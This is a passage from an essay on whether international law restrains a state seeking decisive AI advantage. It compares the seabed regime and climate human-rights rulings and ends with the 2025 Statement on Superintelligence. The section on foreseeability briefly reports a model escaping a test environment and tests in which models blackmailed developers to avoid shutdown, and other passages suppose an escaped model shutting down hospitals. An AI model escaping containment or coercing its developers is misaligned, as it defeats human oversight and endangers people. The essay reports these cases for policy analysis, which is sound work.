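The Outer Space Treaty had taken effect only weeks before Pardo spoke. *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a summary by the UN's space office (UNOOSA), lists the treaty's main rules. No state may acquire any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. States may not station weapons of mass destruction there, and they may use the Moon only for peaceful purposes.

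The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Outer Space Treaty. In 1967 neither could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so each had reason to give up a claim that it might have lost anyway. The two rivals thus adopted the same kind of insurance that Bostrom and his colleagues recommend to competitors in AI. But the treaty does less than the seabed rules. It makes space "the province of all mankind" without creating an authority to manage it or a fund to share the proceeds. The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further and called the Moon the common heritage of mankind, but no country that can launch its own astronauts has ratified it. In 2015, Congress gave American companies the right to own whatever they extract from asteroids, on the theory that taking the ore is different from claiming the asteroid.

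### What the status would require of AI

Common heritage status has four main elements, all found in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, which reproduces Articles 136 to 149 of the Convention.

Under Article 137, no state, company or person may take any part of the seabed, and other states may not recognize an attempt to do so. A mining company that works under the Authority's rules may still sell the nodules it brings up, but it never owns the ground they came from. A similar rule for AI could let companies own and sell their models while forbidding any state to take control of the technology as a whole. It would be hard to tell when a state had broken this rule, because a lead in AI grows gradually, whereas a seabed claim has a boundary that can be drawn on a map.

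The International Seabed Authority manages the seabed's resources on behalf of "mankind as a whole", to whom the rights belong. Odunton (2012), in *The work of the International Seabed Authority*, counted 162 member states and twelve signed exploration contracts. An AI authority might similarly license the largest data centers or training runs, much as American officials proposed in 1946 that an international body own the world's atomic plants.

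*Shared benefits.* Article 140 requires the Authority to share the economic benefits fairly, with particular regard to the needs of developing countries. Pardo had asked for poor countries to come first. Nobody has mined anything commercially yet, so there are no mining profits to share.

*Peaceful use.* Article 141 opens the seabed to all states "exclusively for peaceful purposes". This element is the most relevant to dominance, since a state could renounce ownership, share all its profits and still rule others by force. It would also be the hardest to apply to AI. Pardo pointed out in 1969 that often only the use of a technology shows whether it is peaceful. A model that helps engineers find and fix security holes in a hospital's software could find the same holes for an attacker. A mining ship is easy to see from the air, but to learn what a model is doing, inspectors would need to look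 inside the data center and probably read users' requests.

### Whether anyone made it

The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse developed the philosophical case for common heritage in *On Global Justice* (2012), building on the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. He argues that everyone needs the earth's resources to live and that no human being created them. So nobody can claim them on the ground of having produced them, and it makes no moral difference who was born nearest. Risse concludes that humanity owns the earth in common.

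Risse's idea of common ownership is fairly modest. It entitles everyone to the opportunity to meet their basic needs, and property rules are unjust if they deny anyone that opportunity. It does not entitle each person to an equal share of everything or to a veto over what others do with their part. Even if AI belonged to humanity in this sense, a dominant state could satisfy the requirement by keeping everyone fed and housed.

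AI probably does not belong to humanity in this sense, because people built it. Seabed nodules formed naturally over millions of years, while a language model would not exist without its engineers and the investors who paid for the chips. John Locke argued in the 1680s that people acquire property by mixing their labor with what nature provides. A company that has spent billions training a model has a stronger claim of this kind than one that finds ore.

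Someone who wants to treat AI as common property can answer that its makers relied on a resource they did not make. Developers train language models on an enormous body of writing that people have produced over centuries. Removing any one writer's work would hardly change a model, but the model could not exist without the body of writing as a whole. This suggests that writers hold the claim collectively. Risse has made a similar proposal for data, which he calls "collectively generated patterns" and would bring under a form of collective control.

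This is a good argument for making AI companies pay something back, but a weaker one for the cosmopolitan claim. The model also needed chips and engineers, so its dependence on the text does not settle how large the writers' share should be. The writing also remains after training, whereas a nodule that one company has lifted is gone for everyone else. And people contributed very unequally. A retired American journalist may have thousands of articles in the training data, while a Bolivian farmer who speaks only Aymara may have nothing. If claims rest on authorship, the farmer has little or none, although a dominant state would have as much power over her as over the journalist, and probably more.

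But the makers' claim has limits too. Locke thought that people who take from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick, a prominent defender of strong property rights, applied this condition to inventors in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that a medical researcher who invents a treatment and sells it only on his own terms wrongs nobody, because without him the patients would have no treatment to buy. By this reasoning, the builder of a superintelligence could keep it and its cures to itself, and perhaps charge for them. But the builder would have no right to use it to disarm and rule other countries, because their people would be worse off than if nobody had built it.

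Critics can also point out that AI is easy to copy. Only one company can take a given nodule, which is partly why rules for sharing the seabed exist, but many countries can run the same AI model at once without depriving each other. This is true of the software, but chips and electricity are scarce, and a model's owner can refuse to release a copy. Also, only one rival can be years ahead of the others. Easy copying also weakens the case for the seabed remedy of access for all, because some capabilities are dangerous if too many people have them.

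The comparison with the seabed works poorly if AI itself is treated as the common heritage. It works better if the thing nobody may appropriate is dominance, which was also what Pardo feared most. But then the moral argument rests on the objection to being ruled by others, and common ownership adds little to it.

### Proposals for AI

There seem to be few proposals to give AI this legal status. *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind* (Khong and Su Wai Mon, 2023) suggests treating the basic components of AI as an intellectual commons, free from intellectual property rights, so that more people can build useful applications. It discusses open licenses as a way to do this. This would help start-ups, but a state with far more chips than anyone else could still pull ahead using the same open components.

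More people call AI a "global public good". *Human Rights In The Age Of Algorithms*, an opinion piece on the Indian legal news site LiveLaw, uses the term, compares AI with the high seas, and calls for a worldwide commitment to fair access. China's president, Xi Jinping, has also called AI a public good for the international community. According to a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, in July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose an international institution for AI.

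The term "public good" implies less than it seems to. Economists use it for things that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be prevented from enjoying, such as the eradication of smallpox. AI fails the second condition, since a company can close a user's account. Even a true public good can come from a single powerful state. The American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites and lets the whole world use their signal for free, but until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own.

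### America and the seabed since 2025

The United States, the most powerful industrial country, has never ratified the Convention, even though the treaty's members rewrote its mining rules in a 1994 agreement largely to suit industrial countries. President Clinton signed the agreement, but ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, and in 2012 thirty-four senators declared their opposition, just enough to block it.

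The United States has relied instead on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which President Carter signed on 28 June 1980. Congress meant it as a stopgap until a treaty was ready. *The Common Heritage of Mankind* (Goldie, 1983) recounts that Alan Beesley, a Canadian ambassador, denounced it nonetheless. The Act disclaims any American sovereignty over the seabed and treats mining there as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. On this view, a company can take everything of value from the seabed without anyone appropriating the seabed itself. A government accused of seeking AI dominance could similarly reply that it was only building data centers.

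In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing under the 1980 Act, including for areas beyond national jurisdiction. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries already held exploration contracts from the Seabed Authority, applied to the United States within days. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that the ban on mining outside the Authority's rules binds even states that have not ratified the Convention. *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026) describes the American policy as a way for companies to bypass UN protections.

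In June 2026, another company, Deep Sea Minerals, cleared a regulatory hurdle for exploring the Pacific seabed, according to *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026). The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency in charge, then certified The Metals Company's application to explore. On 9 November, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reported that the company expected a ruling by mid-December on both its exploration license and its permit to mine commercially in international waters.

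The most effective resistance so far has come from American law. Conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents that the 1980 Act requires it to make public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the government awarded its first seabed leases, off American Samoa, in US federal waters that were never part of the common heritage. Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) reported that a company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, about 19 cents an acre. The sale came days after a court had ruled against the process, according to Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026). On 30 November, Common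 Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026) reported that a federal court had halted the administration's Pacific mining plans because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered marine life. The court was applying the Endangered Species Act, which Congress could amend.

None of this shows that the United States has a right to take the nodules, since breaking a rule does not refute it. But it suggests that the best time to agree on such a rule is before the resource becomes valuable, and that even an early agreement may not last. Nixon endorsed common heritage when mining was a distant prospect, but his successors changed course as the terms became clear and the minerals came to matter for national security. Governments already believe that AI matters for national security, so the easiest time to agree may have passed.

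The Convention's members have one means of pressure. Article 137 forbids them to recognize rights to minerals taken outside the system, which could make the metal harder to sell, insure or finance. Investors don't seem very worried, as The Metals Company's shares rose 13% on the morning it announced when to expect the permit decision. Still, a mining company needs customers who accept that it owns what it is selling. A state on its way to a decisive AI advantage may also need foreigners to supply chips or host data centers. Their refusal could slow it down until it had the advantage, after which it could do without their recognition.

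## Human rights across borders: the climate rulings applied to AI

The law of the seabed operates mainly between governments. If a company takes nodules in breach of it, other states can protest, but a fisherman in Malta has no case of his own. Human-rights law gives claims to individuals. Most human-rights treaties oblige a state to respect the rights of everyone within its "jurisdiction". If that included foreigners whom a state's AI programme endangers, each of them would have a complaint against that state, however good its intentions. Lawyers call a state's duty to people abroad an extraterritorial obligation. No international court seems to have ruled on one in a case about AI, but several have considered whether states have such duties over climate change, where emissions from some countries also harm people in others.

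### Three ways of coming under a state's jurisdiction

In most of international law, jurisdiction means a state's legal power to make and enforce rules, normally inside its own borders. In human-rights law, it means the link between a state and a person that makes the state answerable for that person's rights. A state can be answerable for the rights of people it has no legal power to govern, such as those living in towns its army occupies after invading a neighboring country.

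Courts agree that a state's jurisdiction can extend abroad in two ways. Under the spatial model, a state has human rights duties to everyone in an area it controls, such as a military base or occupied land. Turkey has these duties in northern Cyprus, where its army has been since 1974. Under the personal model, a state has duties to anyone its agents control. When Turkish agents took custody of the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan at Nairobi airport in 1999, he came under Turkey's jurisdiction while still in Kenya. Judges have stretched this model to cover some targeted killings, including the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006, for which they held Russia responsible.

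Neither model covers much of what an AI programme might do to foreigners. An American company that trains an AI system in Texas does not control Indonesian territory or hold Indonesians in custody. If the system escaped and shut down Jakarta's hospitals, the patients would have to rely on the causal model, under which a state has jurisdiction over people abroad when it controls activities that foreseeably harm them. Courts disagree about whether the causal model is law.

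### The courts that accept it

Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, what states owe to people who might be hurt by damage to the Caribbean Sea. The court answered in November 2017 with an advisory opinion, OC-23/17. It said that when damage crosses a border and violates someone's rights, the victim is under the jurisdiction of the state where the damage began, provided there is a causal link between the damage and the violation, because that state controls the activity and is "in a position to prevent" the harm. The court added that one state's activities should not leave another unable to secure the rights of its own people.

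The judges in OC-23/17 drew partly on the Trail Smelter arbitration. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State, and arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to injure another. That ruling settled a dispute between two governments, but under OC-23/17 people harmed by pollution from another state can have a claim of their own against it.

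The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also set limits. It called extraterritorial jurisdiction exceptional, said that judges should interpret it restrictively, and noted that not every bad effect abroad makes a state responsible. DIPublico's *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR* calls the court the first human-rights court to recognize this kind of jurisdictional link, but criticizes it for not saying more exactly where responsibility stops.

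Eight years later, at the request of Chile and Colombia, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied the causal model to climate change in *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), also known as OC-32/25. The opinion describes climate damage as cross-border by definition, because greenhouse gases never stay over the country that emits them. It requires states to exercise "enhanced due diligence", a standard that Celorio (2025), in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, regards as historic. Among other things, states must assess the risks in depth, use the best available science, monitor the results, supervise companies and cooperate with other countries.

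The judges also held that international law forbids massive and irreversible damage to the environment, and that this ban is peremptory, meaning that no treaty or national interest can justify breaking it. They argued that peremptory rules already protect some human rights, and that these rules would mean little if a state could lawfully destroy the conditions people need to have any rights at all.

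In September 2019, sixteen children, including the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg, took the causal model to the United Nations in petitions against Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey (Tigre and Lichet, *The CRC Decision in Sacchi v. Argentina*, 2021). They could not have named the United States or China, because neither accepts complaints of this kind. The petitions went to the Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the UN's treaty on children's rights. In its *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2021), the committee adopted the Inter-American test and accepted that a state can be responsible for what its emissions do to children abroad, but it dismissed the petitions because the children had not first tried the national courts.

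Lawyers disagreed about the dismissal. AfricLaw's *UNCRC climate decision is a missed opportunity* argues that the committee should have heard the case, in reply to two earlier writers on the same site who thought the dismissal correct. The rule that claimants must first sue in the responsible state's courts could be a serious obstacle for people whom a foreign AI programme puts at risk. A nurse in Jakarta might have to sue in Texas and pay American legal fees, and the harm could occur before the first hearing.

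### The European refusal

Six young people in Portugal sued their own government and 32 others over climate change. Portugal is unusually exposed to it but emits less per person than many of its neighbors, so a victory over Portugal alone would have achieved little. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the claim against Portugal because the six had not gone to Portuguese courts first, and rejected the claims against the other states for lack of jurisdiction.

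The judges accepted that governments control the emissions from their territory, that those emissions hurt people who have no vote there, and that climate change threatens humanity's existence. But they still declined to adopt the causal model. Apart from some cases of deliberate killing, they said, jurisdiction abroad requires control over a person, not just over things that matter to that person. Otherwise, European states would owe duties to "people practically anywhere in the world", and no state could know in advance what it owed to whom.

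The judges also noted that most emissions come from farming, heating, building and transport rather than from a few dangerous plants, so it is hard to trace how much each country has contributed to a particular person's suffering. Finally, they denied that their decision would leave states unaccountable, since each state must answer to the people on its own territory. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, they held Switzerland to that duty the same day, finding that it had violated the Convention by doing too little about climate change, in a case brought by an association of Swiss women. A Portuguese teenager therefore cannot challenge Swiss emissions at all, although Swiss pensioners can do so through such an association.

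Armando Rocha, a law scholar at the Catholic University of Portugal, says that the Duarte decision follows the court's earlier rulings but exposes a gap in human-rights protection. The decision also leaves Europe at odds with the Americas and with the UN committee. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, could have settled this disagreement in its July 2025 climate opinion. Germany and the United States argued against extraterritorial duties, while several countries from the Global South argued for them. The judges confirmed that states must prevent climate harm but said that how far human-rights duties reach depends on each treaty's wording. Jamali (2026), in *Caution and Silence*, interprets this caution as leaving the question open.

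### The smoke and the border

Sanchez Ainsa's *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Extraterritorial Obligations* (*Philosophy & Social Criticism*, 2026) defends the causal model with an example. Suppose a state controls factories whose smoke will give people severe, lasting illnesses. Everyone agrees that the state must protect its own population by cleaning up the factories or closing them. Now suppose the wind carries the same smoke into another state, where another population breathes it.

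On the "humanist" view, people have human rights because they are human and have equal dignity. If so, S1 owes P2 the same protection from this smoke that it owes P1. S1 has already accepted that the smoke is an affront to the dignity of those who breathe it, and people across the border have the same dignity and suffer the same harm. As Sanchez Ainsa puts it, "if a state can kill you, it ought not to". This argument requires S1 to avoid harming P2 and to control companies under its authority, but not to build P2 a hospital.

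Other philosophers hold that human rights arise between a state and the people under its authority. Charles Beitz, who had argued in 1979 for sharing resources across borders, took a view of this kind in *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009). He thought that each state is the first protector of its own residents and that the rest of the world steps in if it fails. The legal philosopher Samantha Besson extends the relationship to anyone under a state's effective authority, at home or abroad, which matches the European rulings well. On her view, a state owes people rights in return for the obedience it expects from them, so Sweden does not owe human rights to a teenager in Lisbon because it gives her no orders. Besson agrees that Sweden may not pollute Portugal, but she bases that duty on the general law on cross-border harm and not on the teenager's human rights.

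Besson could therefore reject the first step of the smoke argument. Perhaps S1 must protect P1 because it governs P1, in which case equal dignity does not extend that duty to P2. Sanchez Ainsa responds with a second argument. Human-rights law exists to protect everyone, as its founding documents declare. It would fail to do so if S1 were accountable only to the people it governs, because S2 does not control the factories and no state would be accountable to P2 for the smoke.

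Sanchez Ainsa argues that even if S1 obeyed the general law on cross-border harm and P2 had clean air as a result, they would not have it as a right, because they could not hold S1 to account if the smoke came back. In the same way, a benevolent dictator's subjects may enjoy excellent health without having a right to it. People under a dominant AI state that treated them well would likewise have no right to that treatment if they could not hold the state to account. The welfare argument had trouble objecting to such a state, because the state leaves people's interests intact.

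Besson's account explains why Canada must provide schools for children in Canada but not for children in Bolivia. It is much less convincing about duties not to harm people. A private citizen who governs nobody may not fill a stranger's house with smoke, so it would be odd if a government needed authority over the stranger before it could wrong her. The causal model therefore has a strong moral basis where a state actively endangers people abroad, as a reckless AI programme would.

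### Data centers and farms

The European objections fit AI less well than they fit climate change. Greenhouse gases come from millions of homes, farms and cars, whereas the most advanced AI models come from a few companies that train them in very large data centers. A government can find these buildings, license them and cut off their electricity. The European Court of Human Rights contrasted ordinary emissions with dangerous installations, and these data centers are much more like the installations. If a model escaped and caused a disaster, investigators might be able to trace the harm to a single laboratory, which nobody can do with a heatwave.

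The number of possible claimants would still be enormous, since an uncontrolled superintelligence could threaten everybody, but more claimants do not always mean more duties. If a government makes a laboratory test its model properly before release, the test costs the same whether it protects one village or eight billion people. Compensation, however, grows with every victim. A court that feared unlimited liability could order prevention and leave compensation to treaties, including any that shared AI's benefits in return for its risks.

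The judges' assurance that each state answers to its own residents also works only in some cases. If American laboratories risk losing control of their AI, Americans are in danger too, and a rule that protects them will also protect Malawians. But if the danger is that the United States will dominate the world, Americans may expect to gain and would have little reason to sue. Malawians would have good reason to sue but would be unable to. The gap in protection would then be far wider than for climate change, which does at least some damage in every country.

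### The right to life and precaution

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might kill everyone. They begin with expert opinion, citing a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which more than a third thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Experts do not agree on the probability of human extinction from AI, but they generally do not put it at zero.

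Druzin and colleagues next invoke the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law. Under this principle, if an activity could do serious and irreversible harm, governments should not delay preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain. Druzin and colleagues regard this as a general principle of international law, so it would bind states that have signed no treaty about AI. They also think it now extends beyond the environment to any threat to humanity's existence.

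Druzin and colleagues then turn to the right to life. A state must not kill people unlawfully, and it must also take active steps to protect them. The precautionary principle determines when it must take those steps. Together, the two principles mean that governments must act now against the risk of extinction from AI, without waiting for proof that the risk is real. Druzin and colleagues find that existing laws do not meet this duty. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires a way to switch off some risky systems but does not directly address extinction.

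The step about the right to life is the most secure. In 1993, methane exploded in a rubbish dump in Istanbul and buried homes in the slum beside it, killing 39 people. An expert report had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier, but they had taken no effective action. In 2004, the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the victims' right to life, although no official had intended harm. Governments have received many warnings about AI, some from the people who build it, so after a disaster they would find it hard to claim they had not known of the danger.

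The claim about precaution is more open to dispute. In 2011, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a "trend" towards making precaution part of the law that binds every state, which implies that it was not yet part of that law. Other courts have avoided the question. The tribunal was also advising only on the duties of countries that sponsor seabed mining, so even if the principle had begun to apply there, it may not extend to AI laboratories.

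The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that the precautionary principle forbids everything if applied consistently, because inaction carries risks too. Aschenbrenner could use the principle to argue for a race, because the permanent dictatorship he fears would also be irreversible. Extinction is worse, but a small chance of it does not automatically outweigh a larger chance of permanent tyranny. Druzin and colleagues make a strong case that states must take the risk of extinction seriously, but to show that states must slow down, one also needs to compare that risk with the risks of slowing down.

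Even a well-established right to life might protect only Americans from American AI. The most useful authority on this question is the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2018 it said that a state's duty to protect life extends to people abroad whose lives its activities, including military ones, affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. This position is close to the causal model. The committee can't force states to accept it, however, and the United States has long maintained that the covenant binds it only within its own territory.

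The Maastricht Principles of 2011 had given a similar answer for economic and social rights. Under them, a state must avoid conduct that creates a real risk to such rights abroad, even if the effects are uncertain. This wording suits AI well, since sudden job losses or a crippled food supply caused by AI could violate those rights without killing anyone directly. But lawyers and activists drafted the principles, and no government has to follow them except where they restate existing law.

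### How foreseeable the harm is

The causal model covers only harm that a state could reasonably foresee, and AI differs sharply from climate change on this point. In OC-32/25, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights relied mainly on reports by the UN's climate panel, which summarize thousands of studies and are widely accepted by governments. Measurements show that the planet is warming, and physicists understand why. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so estimates of the danger rest largely on argument, experiments with weaker systems and surveys in which experts differ enormously.

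A small chance of an enormous harm can matter more than a smaller harm that is certain. If a training run had a 1% chance of killing everybody, the expected toll would be about 80 million deaths, far more than any factory's smoke could cause. But judges usually ask whether officials knew, or should have known, about a specific and real danger, rather than multiplying deaths by probabilities. A disputed 1% chance might not meet that test.

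Events in 2026 have made some of these dangers easier to foresee. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The article also mentions published tests in which models from several companies behaved like blackmailers. These incidents show that laboratories can lose control of a model, which is how the most feared scenarios begin, though they don't show that AI will destroy humanity.

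In a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, said that AI that escapes from testing or blackmails its developers to avoid a shutdown "is AI that is too powerful" (Türk, 2026, in *HRC63*). He said that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over it. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines, meaning things that no AI system may do or be able to do. He also asked for independent verification. Raja (2026), in *UN*, notes that he also planned to write to AI companies, urging them to reduce the risks within their control.

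Including the supply chains was shrewd, because the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and, unlike the United States, is subject to the European Convention on Human Rights. A Dutch resident might argue, as the Swiss association did about emissions, that her government fails to protect her if it supplies a reckless AI race. She would not need the causal model to establish jurisdiction, since she lives on Dutch territory. It is very uncertain whether she would win, because a court would have to decide how far Dutch machines had contributed to a danger created in Texas.

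Türk's red lines concern what AI systems do, so a government with perfectly obedient superintelligence could respect every one of them and still dominate the world. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people had already signed an appeal for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but The Next Web reported that no such agreement existed when Türk spoke. The Human Rights Council can't impose one, and the countries that host the largest AI companies are free to ignore it.

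### The states that matter most

The United States and China have accepted fewer of these duties than most countries. The table shows which of the relevant treaties each has joined. A state that has signed a treaty without ratifying it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but need not carry out its terms.

| Treaty | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | ratified in 1992 | signed in 1998, never ratified |
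| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | signed in 1977, never ratified | ratified in 2001 |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | signed in 1995, never ratified | ratified in 1992 |
| American Convention on Human Rights | signed in 1977, never ratified | not open to China |

Neither the United States nor China lets individuals complain to the UN committees that monitor the two covenants. The causal model has the strongest legal support in Latin America, where several governments accept the judgments of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights but none is close to building superintelligence. The court says that all members of the Organization of American States, including the United States, should take its climate opinion into account, but it cannot order the United States to do so. The right to life probably binds China even without the covenant, because most lawyers regard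 the ban on arbitrary killing as part of the general law that applies to every state, but there is no such agreement about the causal model.

Governments also tend to exempt national security from their rules on AI. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national-security purposes. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which Druzin and colleagues call the first binding international treaty on AI's risks, leaves out national defense and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. A state that wanted a decisive advantage would describe its programme as defense or national security. These exemptions limit AI law but do not cancel the right to life. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows governments to suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the nation, but not the right to life. Secrecy would be a bigger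 practical obstacle, because a victim abroad can't easily show that a danger was foreseeable if the evidence is classified.

### A safe lead

If a court overcame all these difficulties and applied the causal model to the United States, it would probably require the country to act with care. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes a June 2026 UN report on states' duties throughout the life of an AI system. The report's central concept is due diligence. In practice, American officials might have to assess the risks to Indonesians as well as to Americans, publish what they could, inspect the laboratories and stop a training run that nobody could make safe. If they did all this, the United States would still be free to stay ahead of every other country.

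The duty of care would still rule out some ways of seeking an advantage. A government that skipped tests because a rival was three months behind would endanger foreigners for its own advantage, much as S1 would if it removed the filters from its chimneys to undercut S2's factories. Human-rights law would therefore forbid a state from seeking a decisive advantage that it could gain only by racing recklessly. But the law on foreseeable harm would do little to constrain a state that could gain the advantage safely, until that state used its power against somebody.

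International law draws a similar line between having weapons and using them to coerce others. In 1986, in a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that no general rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself, unless the state has accepted such a limit. Both covenants open with the same article, which gives all peoples the right to determine their political status, so the United States has accepted that right through one covenant and China through the other. A dominant state would clearly violate this right if it picked Malawi's government, but it would be much harder to accuse if it had the power to do so and chose not to.

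The climate rulings could be extended from using dominance to seeking it in two ways. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in OC-23/17 that a state's activities should not leave another unable to secure its people's rights, and a decisive AI advantage would leave every other government in that position. OC-32/25 bans irreversible damage to the natural conditions on which all rights depend, and perhaps that ban should cover the political conditions too. Both arguments are attractive, but they go well beyond what the judges decided, which concerned pollution and the climate. A balance of power is also a strange thing to protect as a human right, since many people have suffered under governments that it kept in place.

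The older models of jurisdiction would become relevant if the advantage turned into rule. The European Court of Human Rights has held Russia responsible for abuses in Transnistria, a breakaway part of Moldova, because Russian military, political and economic support kept the separatist government there in power. A state that propped up governments all over the world in this way would owe human-rights duties to much of humanity, even according to courts that reject the causal model. But the European court has repeatedly said that being able to affect people abroad does not by itself bring them under a state's jurisdiction. On this view, people in Lagos would have no claim against a state that could overpower Nigeria until it began to control them.

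## A say for everyone affected: the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The judges in the climate cases asked whether a state had harmed people abroad. Someone who believes in democracy can object before any harm occurs, because those people had no say in the decision that endangered them. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that would make public agreement a condition of building superintelligence.

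The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its release on 22 October. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists among the signatories AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Mike Mullen, once America's most senior military officer. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, who held a senior post in Donald Trump's first White House, also signed.

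Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of that month, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The Statement's page now shows 71,390 signatures, while the Institute's list of open letters shows 134,015. It is unclear why the two counts differ. Even the larger count represents about one person in 61,000 worldwide, so the signatures cannot themselves count as buy-in.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense. His description fits the condition about scientific consensus, but the condition about the public goes further. A superintelligence that every scientist thought safe would still be illegal if the public refused it.

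### Which public

The Statement does not specify whether "public buy-in" means the agreement of Americans, of the people of every country separately, or of humanity as a whole. It also sets no threshold for "strong" buy-in and does not assign anyone to measure it. A March 2026 declaration, which campaigners republish in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions and is no more specific.

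Proposals to turn the idea into a treaty have concentrated on safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how governments might carry out the prohibition, possibly for decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges that experts do not yet agree on what would justify resuming development, and suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China. Such a survey would help establish a scientific consensus, but only between two countries, and it would leave out the public.

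The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans with the Statement. Hardin reports that 64% wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that AI developers had never asked "humanity" for permission and added, "We did". But the poll sampled only Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But the poll found that 5% supported the present *unregulated* development, and the other 95% may include people who would be happy with a regulated race.

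The cosmopolitan claim depends heavily on which public must give its buy-in. If American buy-in is enough, a majority of Americans, about 2% of the world's population, could authorize their government to dominate everyone else. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports that some prominent researchers hold a much stricter view: building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition. This is the democratic version of the argument against decisive advantage, and it applies even to a state that would treat everyone well, because nobody outside that state agreed to live under its power.

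It also answers the suggestion by Bostrom and his colleagues that a superintelligence might learn what people want without asking them. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer from someone's superior knowledge that they have a right to be in charge. For example, a dentist knows more about your teeth than you do but still needs your permission to pull one.

### Everyone affected, or everyone under command

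Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, attributes its appeal to a basic intuition about the purpose of democracy, since people without a say are at the mercy of forces they can't control. The principle is hard to apply because it is difficult to list everyone affected.

Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), followed the all-affected principle to its conclusion. He began with a problem that democrats usually ignore. Voters cannot choose the first electorate by voting, because someone must already have decided who can take part in that vote. Goodin thought the principle offered the best solution.

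Suppose that only people whom a decision actually affects may vote on it, and that the question is whether America should build an AI able to disarm every other country. Building it would transform life in Nigeria, but not building it would leave life there much as before, so officials would need to know the result before they could decide whether Nigerians may vote. To avoid this, they could include everyone whom *any* possible result might affect. But an electorate also chooses which questions to vote on, and it could put almost anything on the agenda, including a war with any other country. Goodin concluded that, taken strictly, the principle gives practically everyone in the world a vote on practically everything. Ghanaians, for example, would vote on American interest rates.

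Goodin saw this as a democratic case for world-level institutions, though many readers would treat it as a refutation. He also considered substitutes for cases where a worldwide vote is impractical. A state could accept limits on what it does to outsiders, or compensate them. Limits are more useful here. A state that can't give everyone a vote on a decision that would remake everyone's life should not make that decision alone, and this conclusion doesn't depend on first building a world parliament.

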